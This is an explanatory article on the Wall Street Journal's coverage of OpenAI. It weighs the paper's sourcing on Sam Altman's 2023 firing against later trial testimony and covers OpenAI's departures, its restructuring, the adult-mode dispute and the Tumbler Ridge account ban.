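# The Wall Street Journal's reporting on OpenAI, xAI and other AI companies

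## Who reports on AI companies for the Wall Street Journal, and how?

The Wall Street Journal is an American daily business and finance newspaper owned by News Corp, the Murdoch family's media group, through its subsidiary Dow Jones. Since November 2023, its reporters have published a series of exclusives about how the leading AI companies are run. The best-known ones are about OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. Its directors dismissed their chief executive, Sam Altman, and agreed to take him back four days later. Many people know the Journal's reporting only through other outlets, because the paper charges for access.

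### OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a for-profit arm to raise money, capped what investors could earn from it, and left the nonprofit's board in charge of both. *Artificial*, a podcast series that the Wall Street Journal completed in early 2024, describes the board as having six members in November 2023: Sam Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three independent directors. According to OpenAI, the board was responsible to humanity, not to investors, and investors had no vote on who ran the company.

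Four directors, Sutskever and the three independents, were enough to remove Altman. Microsoft, the biggest investor, learned of the removal a couple of minutes before the public did. Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist who had invested $50 million, learned of it from a phone call.

OpenAI was private, so it did not have to file a public notice when its chief executive left, as companies listed on an American stock exchange do. Its directors also answered to no shareholders who could vote them out. The board said that Altman had been "not consistently candid" and gave no examples. At a staff meeting soon afterwards, according to the podcast, Sutskever told employees that they would never find out what Altman had done. To learn more, outsiders needed someone with inside knowledge to talk to a reporter.

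### The reporters

Three reporters investigated AI companies for the Journal. Keach Hagey had spent years covering media owners such as Rupert Murdoch and Sumner Redstone, which meant covering fights over who controls a company. She later wrote a biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025). Deepa Seetharaman had been the paper's lead reporter on Facebook before she turned to AI. Berber Jin covered startups and their investors, the field where Altman had spent much of his career before OpenAI.

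Seetharaman has since left the Journal after a decade there, as Roush (2025) announced that April in *WSJ tech reporter Seetharaman departing*. She returned to Reuters, where she began her career, and the National Press Foundation lists AI and OpenAI as her subjects there. Any story she has written on OpenAI since then is a competitor's work, so it offers some corroboration where it agrees with the Journal. Hagey and Jin stayed, and in late October 2025 they shared a byline on OpenAI's plans to go public. Maxwell Zeff is the newest of these reporters and covered the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026. Less than a year earlier, Zeff had joined Wired as a senior writer on AI, as Roush (2025) noted in *Wired hires features editor, AI reporter*.

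Around them the Journal has built a much larger team. Robbie Whelan moved from covering Disney and the Hollywood studios to covering chips and Nvidia (Roush, 2025, *WSJ reporter Whelan moves to tech beat*). Several of the newcomers have worked at The Information, a subscription site that competes with the Journal for scoops. Kate Clark, who was an editor and reporter there before spending a year at Bloomberg, joined the Journal to cover venture capital (Roush, 2025, *WSJ hires Bloomberg's Clark to cover startups and venture capital*). Anissa Gardizy arrived in July 2026 to cover cloud computing and AI infrastructure (Roush, 2026, *WSJ hires The Information's Gardizy*). Erin Woo followed in August. She had mainly covered OpenAI, but the Journal assigned her to Google (Roush, 2026, *WSJ hires Woo to cover Google*).

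In the most recent appointment, on December 4, 2026, the paper named Benoît Morenne, previously an energy reporter, to a London post covering the global race to build, finance and regulate AI (Roush, 2026, *Morenne named international tech reporter at WSJ*). In September it had also advertised for an editor in San Francisco to run coverage of AI, venture capital and the "high-stakes race for superintelligence". Roush (2026) reprinted the advertisement in *WSJ seeks an AI and VC editor*. Most of these beats cover the business side of AI, including chips, data centers, startups and big listed companies. None of the notices lists AI safety as a beat. The Journal covers safety mostly when it becomes a dispute over who runs a company or who gets to stay in it.

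### How the reporters make an exclusive

The Journal's reporters learned that OpenAI's board had fired Altman when the board announced it publicly. Seetharaman's father texted her the news, and Hagey was in the woods with her daughter's Girl Scout troop. In the weeks that followed, the Journal reported part of the explanation that no other outlet had.

The three reporters began by speaking to dozens of people, including current and former OpenAI employees, investors, and Altman's friends and former co-workers. Documents are better when reporters can get them, because a company finds it hard to dispute what its own staff wrote. Hagey and Seetharaman had both worked on the Facebook Files, a 2021 series based on internal papers copied by a former employee. The reporters had far fewer documents about Altman's dismissal. They knew that Sutskever had brought the board a list of roughly 20 incidents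 in which he believed Altman had misled executives, but not exactly what was on it, and the podcast says so.

Before publishing a story, Journal reporters ask its subject for comment. Under a rule they call "no surprises," the subject should learn of every significant claim in advance and have time to answer it. Some of the answers on this story were much more useful than others.

- OpenAI declined to make Altman available, and a spokesperson said that the senior leadership had been unanimous in asking for his return.
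- Altman, on complaints from employees at his first startup, said that he did not recall any beyond the annual review of the chief executive.
- Sutskever did not respond. His lawyer said that some accounts of his actions were inaccurate.

The lawyer's statement, as the podcast gives it, does not identify the accounts in question, so a reader knows that something in the story may be wrong but can't tell what to discount.

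After the Journal publishes a story, other outlets cover it too, and much of their coverage relies on the Journal's article. On October 1, 2026, the Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers who had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), a small site's digest of the coverage whose writer could not open the Journal's article, lists TechCrunch, Quartz, Fox Business and Decrypt as outlets that based their articles on the Journal's. Some details changed between outlets. The outside organization became an "AI safety advocacy group" in the Washington Examiner's headline and an "AI safety firm" in The Independent's, which are different kinds of organization.

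The article also changed after publication. Its first version did not name the three researchers. An updated version, citing anonymous sources, identified them as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. TechCrunch told its readers that it had not confirmed the names. Within eight days of the first version, the three had published a letter about their firing, and OpenAI had defended the decision in a public post. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press report, covered both statements and credited the Journal with having the story first.

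### What readers can check when the source is anonymous

An anonymous source is someone whose identity the reporter knows but does not publish. Reporters usually describe such a source as a person "familiar with the matter", which could mean a director who voted on it or a friend who heard about it, so readers have to trust the reporter's judgement of the source.

Readers can check what the company said on the record and which claims it did not address. They can see whether a second outlet found its own sources or only cited the first, since five articles that cite the Journal are still one piece of reporting. They can also wait for more evidence. On October 3, the names of the three researchers rested on anonymous sources, but by October 9 the researchers' own signatures had confirmed them. The Journal's sources did not settle in public what information had changed hands, and OpenAI was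 not specific about it either in the statement that Chan quotes.

Sources' motives are harder to check. When the board dismissed Altman, OpenAI's employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at almost $90 billion, and the dismissal froze the sale. Employees and investors therefore had a large financial interest in his return, and both groups were among the dozens who talked. The former directors had reputations to defend. These interests don't make anyone's account false, but readers can't weigh them without knowing who the sources are. Having many sources helps less than it seems to, because ten people can all repeat what one colleague told them.

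The wording sometimes gives a clue to the sourcing. In the Wall Street Journal's podcast, Seetharaman introduces the board's doubts about Altman with "our understanding is" and then says somebody compared them to many small paper cuts. This is best treated as a second-hand account of how directors felt, which is useful but weaker evidence than a director's own statement.

### On the record

One director did speak under her own name. Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and one of the three independent directors, gave the podcast an interview. Named sources usually say less than anonymous ones, and Toner declined to answer many of the questions. Citing an internal investigation then under way, she would not discuss Altman's relationship with the board, whether OpenAI was close to human-level AI, or whether she had told the board about a paper of hers that had angered Altman.

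In an on-camera interview, even a hesitation or a refusal to answer is on the record and can be news. In March 2024, for example, Joanna Stern, then the Journal's personal technology columnist, interviewed Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, about Sora, a model that generates video from a written description. Stern asked what data OpenAI had used to train Sora, and Murati said it was publicly available and licensed data. When Stern asked whether that included YouTube videos, Murati, visibly uncomfortable, said, "I'm actually not sure about that." She was also unsure about Facebook and Instagram, then declined to go into details. After the interview, she confirmed that the sources included Shutterstock, a stock-image company with which OpenAI had a licence.

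The clip spread widely, and Murati's expression became a meme. Viewers disagreed about whether it was worse for a technology chief not to know what had gone into her own product or to know and refuse to say. The exchange doesn't show which was true of Murati, or that OpenAI trained Sora on YouTube videos, but it made the question hard for the companies to avoid. Within weeks YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, said that he had no direct knowledge of such use but that it would clearly violate the site's terms. The New York Times then reported that OpenAI had transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos to train its language model GPT-4.

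Stern's interview is all on video and used no anonymous sources, so nobody had to trust her judgement of a source's reliability. This method depends on an executive agreeing to an interview, though, and executives seldom do so during a crisis. Stern had left the Journal by April 2026, when Talking Biz News listed an item on why she left.

### The opinion pages, and the owner's contract with OpenAI

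The Journal's newsroom and opinion pages have separate editors and staffs. The news side has at times wanted a clearer separation, as in July 2020, when more than 280 employees asked the publisher to make the difference clearer to readers. Christopher Mims writes a technology column that argues a case but belongs to the news side. In May 2024 he wrote that the AI revolution was already losing steam, a judgment that became outdated over the next two years. The editorial board, which speaks for the opinion pages and generally favors free markets, has mostly opposed new regulation of AI.

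Neither wall keeps out the business interests of the Journal's owner, News Corp. On May 22, 2024, News Corp and OpenAI announced a multi-year agreement that lets OpenAI show material from the Journal and other News Corp titles in its answers and use it to improve its products. The announcement gave no price, but the Journal reported that the deal could be worth more than $250 million over five years, or about $50 million a year, with some of it in credits for OpenAI's technology. Three weeks earlier, The Information had reported that Google would pay News Corp $5 million to $6 million a year, so OpenAI became a much more important customer. OpenAI's payments would equal only about half a percent of News Corp's total revenue of around $10 billion, but licensing existing articles costs the company almost nothing.

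Since then the Journal has disclosed in its stories about OpenAI that News Corp has a content-licensing partnership with the company. The disclosure omits the amount and the fact that News Corp also promised to share journalistic expertise with OpenAI, which makes the relationship a little closer than the sale of an archive.

Jessica Lessin, the founder of The Information and a former Journal reporter, argued in The Atlantic that same week that publishers signing such deals were repeating an old mistake by trading their work to technology companies for short-term money. She objected more on business grounds than over editorial independence. Robert Thomson, News Corp's chief executive, presented the agreement as a new standard for the value of journalism. He had told investors earlier that year that he preferred negotiating with technology companies to suing them, but in October 2024 Dow Jones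 and the New York Post, both owned by News Corp, sued the AI search company Perplexity for copyright infringement.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the contract has softened the Journal's reporting. The paper has kept publishing stories unwelcome to OpenAI, including the one about the three researchers, which is some evidence that it has not. But readers would not know if an editor had quietly dropped a story. Turning to other outlets does not avoid the problem, because the New York Times has been suing OpenAI since December 2023 and the Associated Press licensed part of its archive to the company in July 2023.

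## Why did OpenAI's board fire Sam Altman, according to the Journal, and has the account held up?

OpenAI's directors announced on November 17, 2023 that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, and the Journal could not at first explain what they meant. Sixteen months later it published a list of specific incidents, and in the spring of 2026 several of the people involved testified about many of those incidents in a federal court in Oakland, California. Most of the account has held up, but the main reports of the trial don't mention one of the claims, and the Journal's explanation of why the directors kept quiet looks weaker than it did.

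### Five days without an explanation

On the Saturday after the firing, Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, told staff in a memo that it had nothing to do with "malfeasance" or with the company's financial, safety or security practices. He blamed a "breakdown in communication" between Altman and the board, as Oreskovic (2023) reported in *Here are the latest twists in the OpenAI shakeup*, citing Axios. On Sunday the directors said in a second statement that Altman's behavior and lack of transparency had undermined their ability to supervise the company. Neither the memo nor the statement gave an example. Elon Musk guessed that OpenAI had discovered something dangerous, while the title of The Nation's *How Sam Altman Ran Afoul of the Keepers of the AI Faith* suggested a clash over beliefs about AI.

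The Journal reported that week that Sutskever had been central to the firing, and that Brian Chesky, the chief executive of Airbnb, and the businesswoman Laurene Powell Jobs were being considered for a new board. But it could not say what Altman was supposed to have concealed. On The Wall Street Journal's podcast two months later, Hagey called the lack of examples a problem "regardless of whether they had the goods or not."

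### "Sam Altman's Knack for Dodging Bullets"

The Journal first answered this question at length in *Sam Altman’s Knack for Dodging Bullets*, published in late December 2023. The Indian business paper Mint reprinted it on December 26 as Seetharaman's *Altman's knack for dodging bullets* (2023). The article's main claim is that Altman had lost the confidence of several leaders at each of the three organizations he had run, and had emerged from each crisis more powerful.

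Senior employees at Loopt, Altman's first startup, which made an app for tracking friends on a map, twice urged the board to fire him for what they called deceptive and chaotic behavior. They also complained that he had diverted engineers to work on a gay dating app. The board kept him. Most of this comes from anonymous sources, but Mark Jacobstein, Loopt's former chief operating officer, spoke under his own name. He said that when Altman imagines something to be true, it "sort of becomes true in his head," which Jacobstein considered an extraordinary trait in an entrepreneur.

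Partners at Y Combinator, which funds and coaches startups, believed that Altman was putting personal projects, including OpenAI, ahead of his job as the firm's president. In 2019 the firm's leaders asked him to resign. Paul Graham, who founded the firm with his wife, Jessica Livingston, told the Journal that if anyone had fired Altman, it was Livingston. He added that "fired" was the wrong word, because Altman had immediately agreed to resign. Altman then announced on the firm's website that he would become its chairman, which the partners had never approved.

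Sutskever went to fellow directors in early October 2023 with his roughly 20 examples. He was upset that Altman had promoted another researcher, Jakub Pachocki, to director of research, and saw this as part of a habit of promising the same job to two people. Tasha McCauley, an independent director, objected to Altman telling her that he needed to know whenever directors spoke to employees. Some on the board took this as an attempt to limit their power. Altman had also left one director with the false impression that another wanted Helen Toner off the board.

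Altman lost people's confidence three times, but the complaints differed, and the pattern is looser than the article's framing suggests. Y Combinator's partners objected mainly to his divided attention. Loopt's directors heard the complaints and sided with him. OpenAI's board was the only one that heard complaints about his honesty and acted on them.

The Washington Post had already linked the firing to Altman's exit from Y Combinator. In December 2023, it also reported that senior OpenAI employees had described him to the board as psychologically abusive, and that their complaints were a major factor in the board's decision. The Journal's article added more detail about how the firing came about, including an exchange between Altman and Chesky on the day it happened. Chesky asked why he had been fired, and Altman guessed that it was either the row with Toner or Sutskever's complaints. The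 directors had told him almost nothing, but both guesses are part of the explanation the Journal eventually gave.

### What came out in 2024

The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive when it fired Altman. Her part in the events before the firing was not reported until March 2024, when The New York Times wrote that she had taken concerns about his leadership to the board in the preceding weeks. Isaac (2024), one of the paper's reporters, announced the article on Twitter.

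A day later OpenAI published a summary of the review it had commissioned from the law firm WilmerHale. The firm attributed the firing to a loss of trust and found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal." That wording means the directors did not have to fire him, but it leaves open whether they had good reason to. The firm also faulted the directors for not realizing how badly the firing would destabilize the company and for giving Altman no chance to answer their concerns, as Gerut (2024) reported in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*. The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that WilmerHale had produced no written report, so outsiders cannot check how the firm reached its view. Altman said that new directors received oral briefings on the findings, but a person involved disputed that.

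Toner gave her own account in May 2024. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) led with her statement that "we learned about ChatGPT on Twitter." She also said that Altman had concealed his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund and had given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. She said two executives had brought screenshots to support their complaints. Toner had therefore already described on the record, in outline, much of what the Journal published in 2025.

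### The 2025 excerpt, and the same people under oath

In March 2025 the Journal ran an excerpt from Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist*, under the headline "The Secrets and Misdirection Behind Sam Altman's Firing From OpenAI." According to a passage quoted in lennxa's *The Real Story Behind Sam Altman's Firing From OpenAI*, the excerpt draws on interviews with "dozens of people" who lived through the events. *OpenAI Saga Part 4*, a secondary account, reports more than 250 interviews for the whole book. Because the book covers all of Altman's life, "dozens" is the better guide to how many interviewees knew anything about the firing.

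In Hagey's telling, the directors' doubts about Altman hardened in the summer of 2023, when one of them learned by chance that something was odd about the startup fund. In late September Sutskever phoned Toner, which he almost never did, and after some hesitation told her, "You should talk to Mira more." Murati then told Toner that for weeks Altman had brought the head of human resources to every meeting with her, and had stopped only when she agreed to keep some things from the directors. She and Sutskever sent directors long PDF files of evidence in self-deleting Gmail messages. Al-Sibai recounts in *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI* that the other directors were so nervous that they suspected Sutskever was a spy testing their loyalty. On November 16 the four of them voted to fire Altman.

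Witnesses testified about much of this in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk, who helped found OpenAI, sued it in 2024 for abandoning its charitable mission, and at the trial his lawyers used the firing to attack Altman's credibility. Sworn testimony is better evidence than an anonymous quotation, because the witness is named, is cross-examined and risks prosecution for lying. But these witnesses may well have been among Hagey's sources. If so, their testimony shows that they stand by what they told her, but it isn't independent confirmation.

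**The false statement about McCauley.** Toner had co-written an academic paper that criticized how OpenAI released ChatGPT and praised its competitor Anthropic. According to the excerpt, Altman told Sutskever that McCauley thought Toner should leave the board over the paper, but McCauley hadn't said that. Hagey calls this a "particularly egregious lie" and says the directors caught it only because they were in daily contact. McCauley testified about the episode, and TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that Altman had lied about her intentions. She is the best witness to what she said, so this claim is about as well confirmed as it can be without a recording.

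One of Murati's screenshots showed Altman saying that OpenAI's lawyers had exempted GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, from review by the joint safety board, which OpenAI and Microsoft had set up to approve certain releases. The company's top lawyer told her he had not said that. Futurism's *Under Oath* reports that when a lawyer asked Murati in her deposition whether Altman had been telling the truth about this, she answered "no." Her testimony confirms the Journal's version, though it is her word and the top lawyer's against Altman's.

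**The test in India.** Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the joint safety board's approval, and Altman did not tell the directors, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of the excerpt. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's preparations for advanced AI, testified that the release did come before the safety review. She did not think the model posed a huge risk, but she wanted the company to set strong precedents while the stakes were still low. Her testimony confirms that the review was skipped, but the evidence for what Altman knew, and when, is still the directors' account. In *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, a report of the same day's hearing, McCauley connects the lawyers' supposed exemption to a launch in India, which seems to conflate two separate incidents.

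OpenAI's $175 million fund for investing in startups belonged to Altman personally. Altman said the arrangement was temporary and made for tax reasons, and that he did not benefit from it. McCauley testified that directors worried about his failure to disclose potential conflicts of interest, which supports the complaint in general terms. The dispute is mainly about whether the arrangement was innocent paperwork and why the directors learned of it only by accident.

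According to the excerpt, Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that the joint safety board had approved three somewhat controversial additions to GPT-4, but Toner found that it had approved only one. This is the easiest claim in the excerpt to check, since approvals leave records, but it has the least support from sworn testimony. The accounts of the trial by Reuters, the Associated Press, The Verge and TechCrunch contain no testimony on it. Toner's earlier remark about inaccurate safety information is consistent with the claim, but she is probably also its source.

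Witnesses also supported Toner's earlier public complaint about the launch of ChatGPT. McCauley said that Altman had not informed the board of the decision to launch it. Shivon Zilis, a director at the time, said that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about it, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so her evidence would carry less weight on its own.

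### Sutskever and Murati

The trial changed the Journal's picture of the two insiders more than its picture of Altman.

The December 2023 article starts its account of Sutskever's role in early autumn, with Pachocki's promotion. The 2025 excerpt says Sutskever had already been waiting for the board's balance to shift enough to allow Altman's removal. He confirmed on the stand that he had been considering it for at least a year, as Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports, and said he wrote up his evidence because the directors asked for it. The promotion therefore seems to have been a final grievance rather than what first made him want Altman removed. The central accusation in his document was a "consistent pattern of lying," but descriptions of the document differ. The Journal first reported about 20 examples, Sutskever's deposition put it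 at 52 pages, and the New Yorker described a dossier of about 70 pages that he had compiled with others. These may be different documents or different counts of the same one.

Sutskever had reasons both to hurt OpenAI and to protect it. He runs a competing company, but he also valued his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion, and testimony that embarrassed its chief executive could put the value of that stake at risk.

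Murati's position is less clear. Sutskever said that he had discussed removing Altman with her "for a long time." Murati testified that Altman had at times deceived her and set executives against one another, but that she had wanted him to stay as chief executive. She said her criticism was "completely management related." Both accounts can be true, since someone can complain bitterly about a boss without wanting the board to fire him. But much of the evidence in Sutskever's document came from Murati, so several of the incidents trace back to one person who says she never wanted Altman removed.

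This matters for the Journal's account of the directors' silence. According to the excerpt, they would not explain the firing largely because the explanation would have exposed Murati as a source. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #12*, spotted the difficulty at the time: protecting Murati was no reason to keep the explanation from Murati herself. (Mowshowitz is a blogger who signs himself Zvi and has followed the affair since 2023.)

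Texts released at the trial make it more awkward. Early on the Monday morning, Murati told Altman that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons," Field (2026) reports in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. If that is right, the directors had explained themselves to her by the third night. Toner complained that Murati showed no interest in telling her own team how much her conversations with directors had contributed to the decision. Toner said Murati was checking which way the wind blew and "didn't realize that she was the wind." It sounds as though the directors and Murati each expected the other to speak up, a less flattering explanation than loyalty to a source. The directors may have started out trying to protect her, but the testimony doesn't settle that.

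### Altman's answer and the verdict

Altman testified on May 12, 2026. He said he disagreed with the testimony that portrayed him as dishonest and called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson," as Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*. Their report contains this general denial but no incident-by-incident rebuttal, so on most of the specific claims the public has the directors' and Murati's version and little from Altman in response.

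Musk's side also paid David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, to say how a nonprofit board should behave. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), he said a board could not accept a chief executive misleading people about a safety review, even if the model turned out to be safe. This standard is stricter than the one WilmerHale seems to have applied, but Schizer was assuming the facts were as Musk's lawyers described them.

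On May 18 the jury found for OpenAI and its executives because Musk had brought his claims after the statute of limitations had expired. The verdict therefore doesn't settle whether Altman misled the board.

### Was it a safety coup?

Zvi read Hagey's excerpt as refuting a theory that has persisted since November 2023, that a faction frightened of AI tried to take over OpenAI or wreck it. He thought her facts showed that the directors fired Altman for ordinary executive misconduct, as any responsible board would have done. He objected to the opening scene, a dinner at which the investor Peter Thiel warns Altman that "the safety people" will destroy OpenAI. He did not doubt that Thiel had said it, but he worried that readers would stop there and believe the theory that the rest of the article disproves. Zvi was not a neutral reader, since he had reached the same conclusion about the firing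 in 2023, but his complaint about the opening is fair.

The trial mostly supports him. Murati's grievances were about management, and Toner said the directors acted because of a pattern of behavior involving Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight. But two of the excerpt's main claims, and the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, are about safety reviews. Murati also texted Altman that the directors did not want his "hand on agi," meaning AI with human-level abilities across the board. And Sutskever confirmed that after the firing the remaining directors met Anthropic to discuss a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership, an idea he was "not excited" about. That meeting is the strongest evidence for the coup theory, but it took place after the vote and concerned what to do with a collapsing company. A fairer reading is that the directors stopped trusting Altman for ordinary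 reasons and thought this mattered more than usual because of what OpenAI was building.

### Would it have mattered in 2023?

Platformer's *We finally know why Sam Altman was fired from OpenAI* responded to the excerpt by asking whether the explanation would have made any difference if people had known it at the time. There is a decent case that it would have. Vinod Khosla, one of Altman's most vocal supporters, told the Journal he had not believed the board could keep Altman out unless it had facts he didn't know about, and the directors did have such facts. Most of the employees who signed the letter demanding Altman's return did not know about the screenshots or the safety board.

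But some of the people who knew more also signed the letter, including Murati, who signed first. Sutskever, who wrote the case against Altman, said he signed to keep the company from being destroyed. Campbell told the jury she had feared that all her colleagues would end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care less about safety than OpenAI did.

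## What has the Journal reported about how OpenAI is run since Altman's return?

Sutskever and Murati, whose complaints helped lead to Altman's dismissal, both left OpenAI in 2024. The Journal described their exits as part of OpenAI's change from a research lab into an ordinary company, a subject it has returned to since. OpenAI has confirmed parts of this reporting but has often disputed what the Journal's sources said about motives.

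### The departures of 2024

Seetharaman published "Turning OpenAI Into a Real Business Is Tearing It Apart" on September 27, 2024, two days after Murati announced her departure. She counted more than 20 researchers and executives who had left that year. According to Slashdot's short summary of the article, *Turning OpenAI Into a Real Business Is Tearing It Apart* (2024), employees complained that launches were rushed, safety testing was inadequate, and the chief executive's promotional tours had detached him from daily operations. OpenAI was trying to raise $6.5 billion at the time.

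Other outlets had been following the departures for months. Jan Leike, who ran a safety team with Sutskever, resigned within hours of him in May, and Fortune (2024) asked that week whether OpenAI was hollowing out its safety staff. About half of the safety-focused employees had left by August, according to an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo that Fortune (2024) reported in October. Kokotajlo was a researcher who had himself resigned in protest, so his figure is best read as an informed guess.

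The most specific complaint in Seetharaman's article was about GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI launched in May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The Journal reported that safety staff had nine days to test it. Their results suggested that the model was safe enough to release, but they worked 20-hour days and had no time to double-check those results. A later analysis found that the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion, meaning the ability to change people's beliefs and talk them into dangerous or illegal acts.

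The Journal's account has decent support. The Washington Post had reported in July, from its own sources, that OpenAI squeezed the tests into about a week. The company acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff but denied cutting corners. In August OpenAI published its own assessment, which rated GPT-4o's persuasiveness in text slightly above the threshold for medium risk. Company rules allowed the release of medium-risk models. There is therefore good evidence that OpenAI rushed the tests, but the persuasion finding sounds worse in the Journal's version than in OpenAI's, and outsiders can't tell whether the two describe the same analysis.

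Seetharaman also reported that OpenAI had tried to get Sutskever back. Murati and Brockman told him that the company might collapse without him, and colleagues brought cards and letters to his home, which Altman also visited. Sutskever seriously considered returning, but Brockman called to withdraw the offer because the leadership could not determine his role or how he would work with Pachocki, who had replaced him as chief scientist. This account rests on anonymous sources. If it's right, OpenAI's leaders were much more worried about losing him than their public farewells suggested.

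Murati's reasons are less clear. She said she wanted time for her own exploration. Before that, according to Fortune, she had often had to settle arguments between safety researchers and the commercial team, which may have worn her out. Two other research leaders, Bob McGrew and Barret Zoph, announced their exits on the same day, and Altman denied that the departures were related to the company's restructuring. Leike did blame OpenAI's priorities, saying that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products." A count of 20 exits includes both people like him and people who were tired of the job or had better offers.

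In June 2024, Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which says it will release nothing until it has built a safe AI far more capable than people. Murati founded Thinking Machines Lab, which builds AI models and tools for customizing them, and announced it in February 2025.

### Altman's other companies

"The Opaque Investment Empire Making OpenAI's Sam Altman Rich" (June 2024), by Jin, Hagey and Tom Dotan, reported that Altman held stakes worth at least $2.8 billion in more than 400 companies, some of which did business with OpenAI or hoped to. Altman had told the US Senate a year earlier that he owned no shares in OpenAI.

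The two most important examples were Reddit and Helion, a nuclear fusion startup. Altman was a large shareholder in Reddit, which had agreed in May to license its users' posts to OpenAI. He was also chairman of Helion, which was negotiating to sell electricity to OpenAI. Reddit's filings had already disclosed his stake, while the Journal learned of the Helion talks from its sources.

OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, replied that Altman had followed the company's conflict-of-interest policies and had been open about his investments. Altman had also stepped back from the talks with Helion, which is the usual remedy, and the Journal's report contains no evidence that he broke a rule. But stepping back helps only if the remaining negotiators feel free to turn down a deal that would enrich their boss, and OpenAI's employees had just seen him return less than a week after being dismissed.

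### The restructuring and the talks with Microsoft

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit would hold shares in it but give up control. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* recounts that former employees and outside experts asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the plan. According to Fortune, they argued that the change would also take away the two officials' power to protect the public's interest in OpenAI. OpenAI answered that the plan would strengthen the nonprofit. In May 2025, after talks with both attorneys general, it dropped the part of the plan that ended the nonprofit's control. Musk's offer in February 2025 to buy the nonprofit's assets had already made it harder to argue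 that they were worth little.

The Journal's main contribution was to report on the private bargaining. In October 2024 it reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had each hired an investment bank to negotiate how much of the new company Microsoft should own. In June 2025 it reported that tensions between the two companies were "reaching a boiling point" and that OpenAI executives had discussed accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive behavior and asking federal regulators to review the companies' contract. The companies replied in a joint statement that talks were continuing and that they were optimistic. In September 2025 the Journal reported that OpenAI executives had talked about leaving California if the state blocked the restructuring, and that about $19 billion of funding depended on the restructuring going through. OpenAI said it had no plans to leave.

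OpenAI filed no public complaint against Microsoft, and it promised California's attorney general that it would stay in the state. The reports of both threats may still have been accurate, since executives discuss many things they never do. But a source on OpenAI's side had a motive to tell the Journal about a possible antitrust complaint, because the report would put pressure on Microsoft even if OpenAI never filed one. The Journal's readers can't tell whether the information came from such a source.

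The deal closed on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the new company and Microsoft about 27 percent, with employees and other investors holding the rest. The Foundation keeps formal control despite its minority stake because it appoints the company's directors and can remove them. Microsoft gained the right to pursue AGI on its own or with other partners, as Windows Central notes.

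How well the Foundation controls the company depends on its directors, nearly all of whom also sit on the company's board. The main exception is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, which can stop a release on safety grounds. When OpenAI (2024) announced that committee, Altman was one of its four leading members, so he was helping to supervise his own decisions. He left it four months later. The Journal covered in detail how OpenAI and Microsoft divided the money, but the attorneys general had more influence over who controls the company, and they published their terms.

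### Adult mode and Tumbler Ridge

Two reports in February 2026 dealt with how OpenAI decides what ChatGPT's users may do, and what happens when staff disagree.

In the first, on February 10, the Journal reported that OpenAI had fired Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president who led its product policy team. Altman had announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT would allow erotic conversations for verified adults, a feature known as "adult mode." Beiermeister told colleagues she opposed it. She worried that OpenAI could not reliably keep teenagers out and that its safeguards against child-exploitation content were too weak. She later went on leave, and OpenAI dismissed her in early January.

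OpenAI's stated reason for Beiermeister's departure was that she had discriminated against a male colleague on the basis of sex. She told the Journal that the allegation was "absolutely false." OpenAI said that she had made valuable contributions and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

The Journal's headline put her opposition and her dismissal side by side, but its reporting establishes only the order of events, not that one caused the other. Determining the cause would require the complaint against her and the investigation's findings, neither of which is public. In March OpenAI postponed adult mode, saying that other work mattered more to more users.

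On February 10 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. Ten days later Georgia Wells reported in the Journal that OpenAI's automated systems had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 for descriptions of gun violence. About a dozen employees debated what to do, and some urged the company's leaders to call the Canadian police. The leaders decided not to, and OpenAI banned the account.

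OpenAI confirmed the ban and the decision. It said the messages had not met its threshold for a referral to police, which was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others, and that reporting people too readily can harm them and their families. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police confirmed that OpenAI had contacted them after the attack. Only the account of the staff debate depends on the Journal's sources. That debate made the story so damaging, because it meant that people inside the company had seen the danger and lost the argument.

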